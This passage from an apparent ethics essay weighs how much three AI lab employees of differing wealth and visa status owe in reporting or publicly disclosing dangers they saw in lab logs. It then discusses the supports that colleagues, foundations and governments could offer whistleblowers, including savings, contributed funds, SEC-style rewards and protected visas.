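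Murphy's row looks odd because his view requires so little of the researcher, who could speak to a newspaper tomorrow and still live comfortably. He could answer that a fair division gives the riskiest tasks to the people best able to bear the risk, so her share is to sign first and speak on camera. But if she has done that and the other 39 still refuse to sign, he would let her stop, whereas Horton would expect her to continue because she would lose so little by it.

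The duty not to contribute applies to all three, even if refusing puts their jobs at risk. If managers ask the visa holder to sign a safety report she knows is false, concern for her children's schooling doesn't entitle her to deceive people who may be hurt. She has more latitude over a minor task that merely keeps the project going. She may reasonably continue it for a few weeks while she finds a transfer or another sponsor, time the wealthy researcher doesn't need.

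The employee who can best bear the loss should be the one who speaks publicly. The researcher therefore has a duty to speak publicly if the official fails to act in time. The other two should report confidentially and offer her their evidence if she can protect their names. If no one else had seen the logs, the visa holder would have a fair excuse for leaving even the confidential report to the researcher.

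The case is harder if the researcher stays silent. Singer would say that her silence changes the circumstances of the other two and so increases what they owe, just as Jane now faces a second drowning child. This seems right for the new hire, who can recover from a lost job, though perhaps not quickly. The visa holder would need a much stronger reason to risk her family's removal from the country, such as good evidence that many people will otherwise die and that her warning has a real chance of preventing those deaths. Strangers can't reasonably expect her to take that risk for a small chance of delaying a release by a week.

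### Preparing before anything goes wrong

Some of these excuses are avoidable. A person who has agreed to drive her friends home can't drink all evening and then use being unfit to drive as an excuse. An employee who knows that her work may one day oblige her to resign has a similar reason not to make resignation impossible.

A well-paid researcher can mostly be asked to save. If her household spends $8,000 a month, $48,000 would support it for half a year. If she earns several times that sum each year and spends all of it on a larger house, the mortgage is a poor excuse for staying silent. Much less can be asked of a new hire who had loans before she took the job, but she can pay them down before she raises her standard of living.

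Employees should also refuse contract terms that forbid criticism, as Kokotajlo did on leaving OpenAI. Refusing is much easier before starting work, when a candidate can still go elsewhere. A sought-after researcher should ask the company to drop these terms for everyone, because a new graduate may have no bargaining power.

A visa holder can consult an immigration lawyer while she still has a job and find out which employers would sponsor her at short notice. She can also try to avoid being the only person who holds important evidence. None of this will make her as free as the wealthy researcher, and she hasn't failed in her duty if she prepares sensibly and going public would still mean giving up too much.

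### What others owe the employee

The public benefits from a good warning, so it is unfair for the person who gives it to bear the whole burden. Her colleagues could start by contributing money. If each of the forty people who saw the logs put $5,000 into a fund, it would hold $200,000, enough to pay a dismissed colleague's lawyer or replace a modest salary for a year. Contributing would let those who can't speak do part of their fair share. Foundations could offer the same help to employees at every lab, with less risk that contributors would be identified.

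Governments can reward whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share. At the SEC's rates, a $20 million fine would yield $2 million to $6 million. That would greatly improve the new hire's finances but mean much less to a researcher with a pay package in the hundreds of millions. Whistleblowers would also get nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.

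Companies worry that rewards encourage false reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to only 47 people, so an AI office would need enough staff to find the few useful tips. Beri and Baker argue that false reports barely weaken the incentive to obey the law if they seldom lead to penalties. Rewards may also make the public doubt a whistleblower's motives, and evidence is mixed on whether they weaken moral motivation. An official with access to the logs can check a whistleblower's claims whatever her motives, so rewards suit confidential reports better than public warnings.

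Money can't replace the visa that a foreign employee might lose along with her job. Beri and Baker propose giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States created for people who help the authorities investigate crime. These visas would do little for an employee whose lab had broken no criminal law, so Congress would have to widen them or create a new permit. Congress could let a worker stay and take another job while officials examined her complaint. To prevent abuse, it could require an official to confirm first that the complaint was serious. A year would give most workers enough time to find a new employer, and it would remove a visa holder's best reason for leaving the warning to somebody else.
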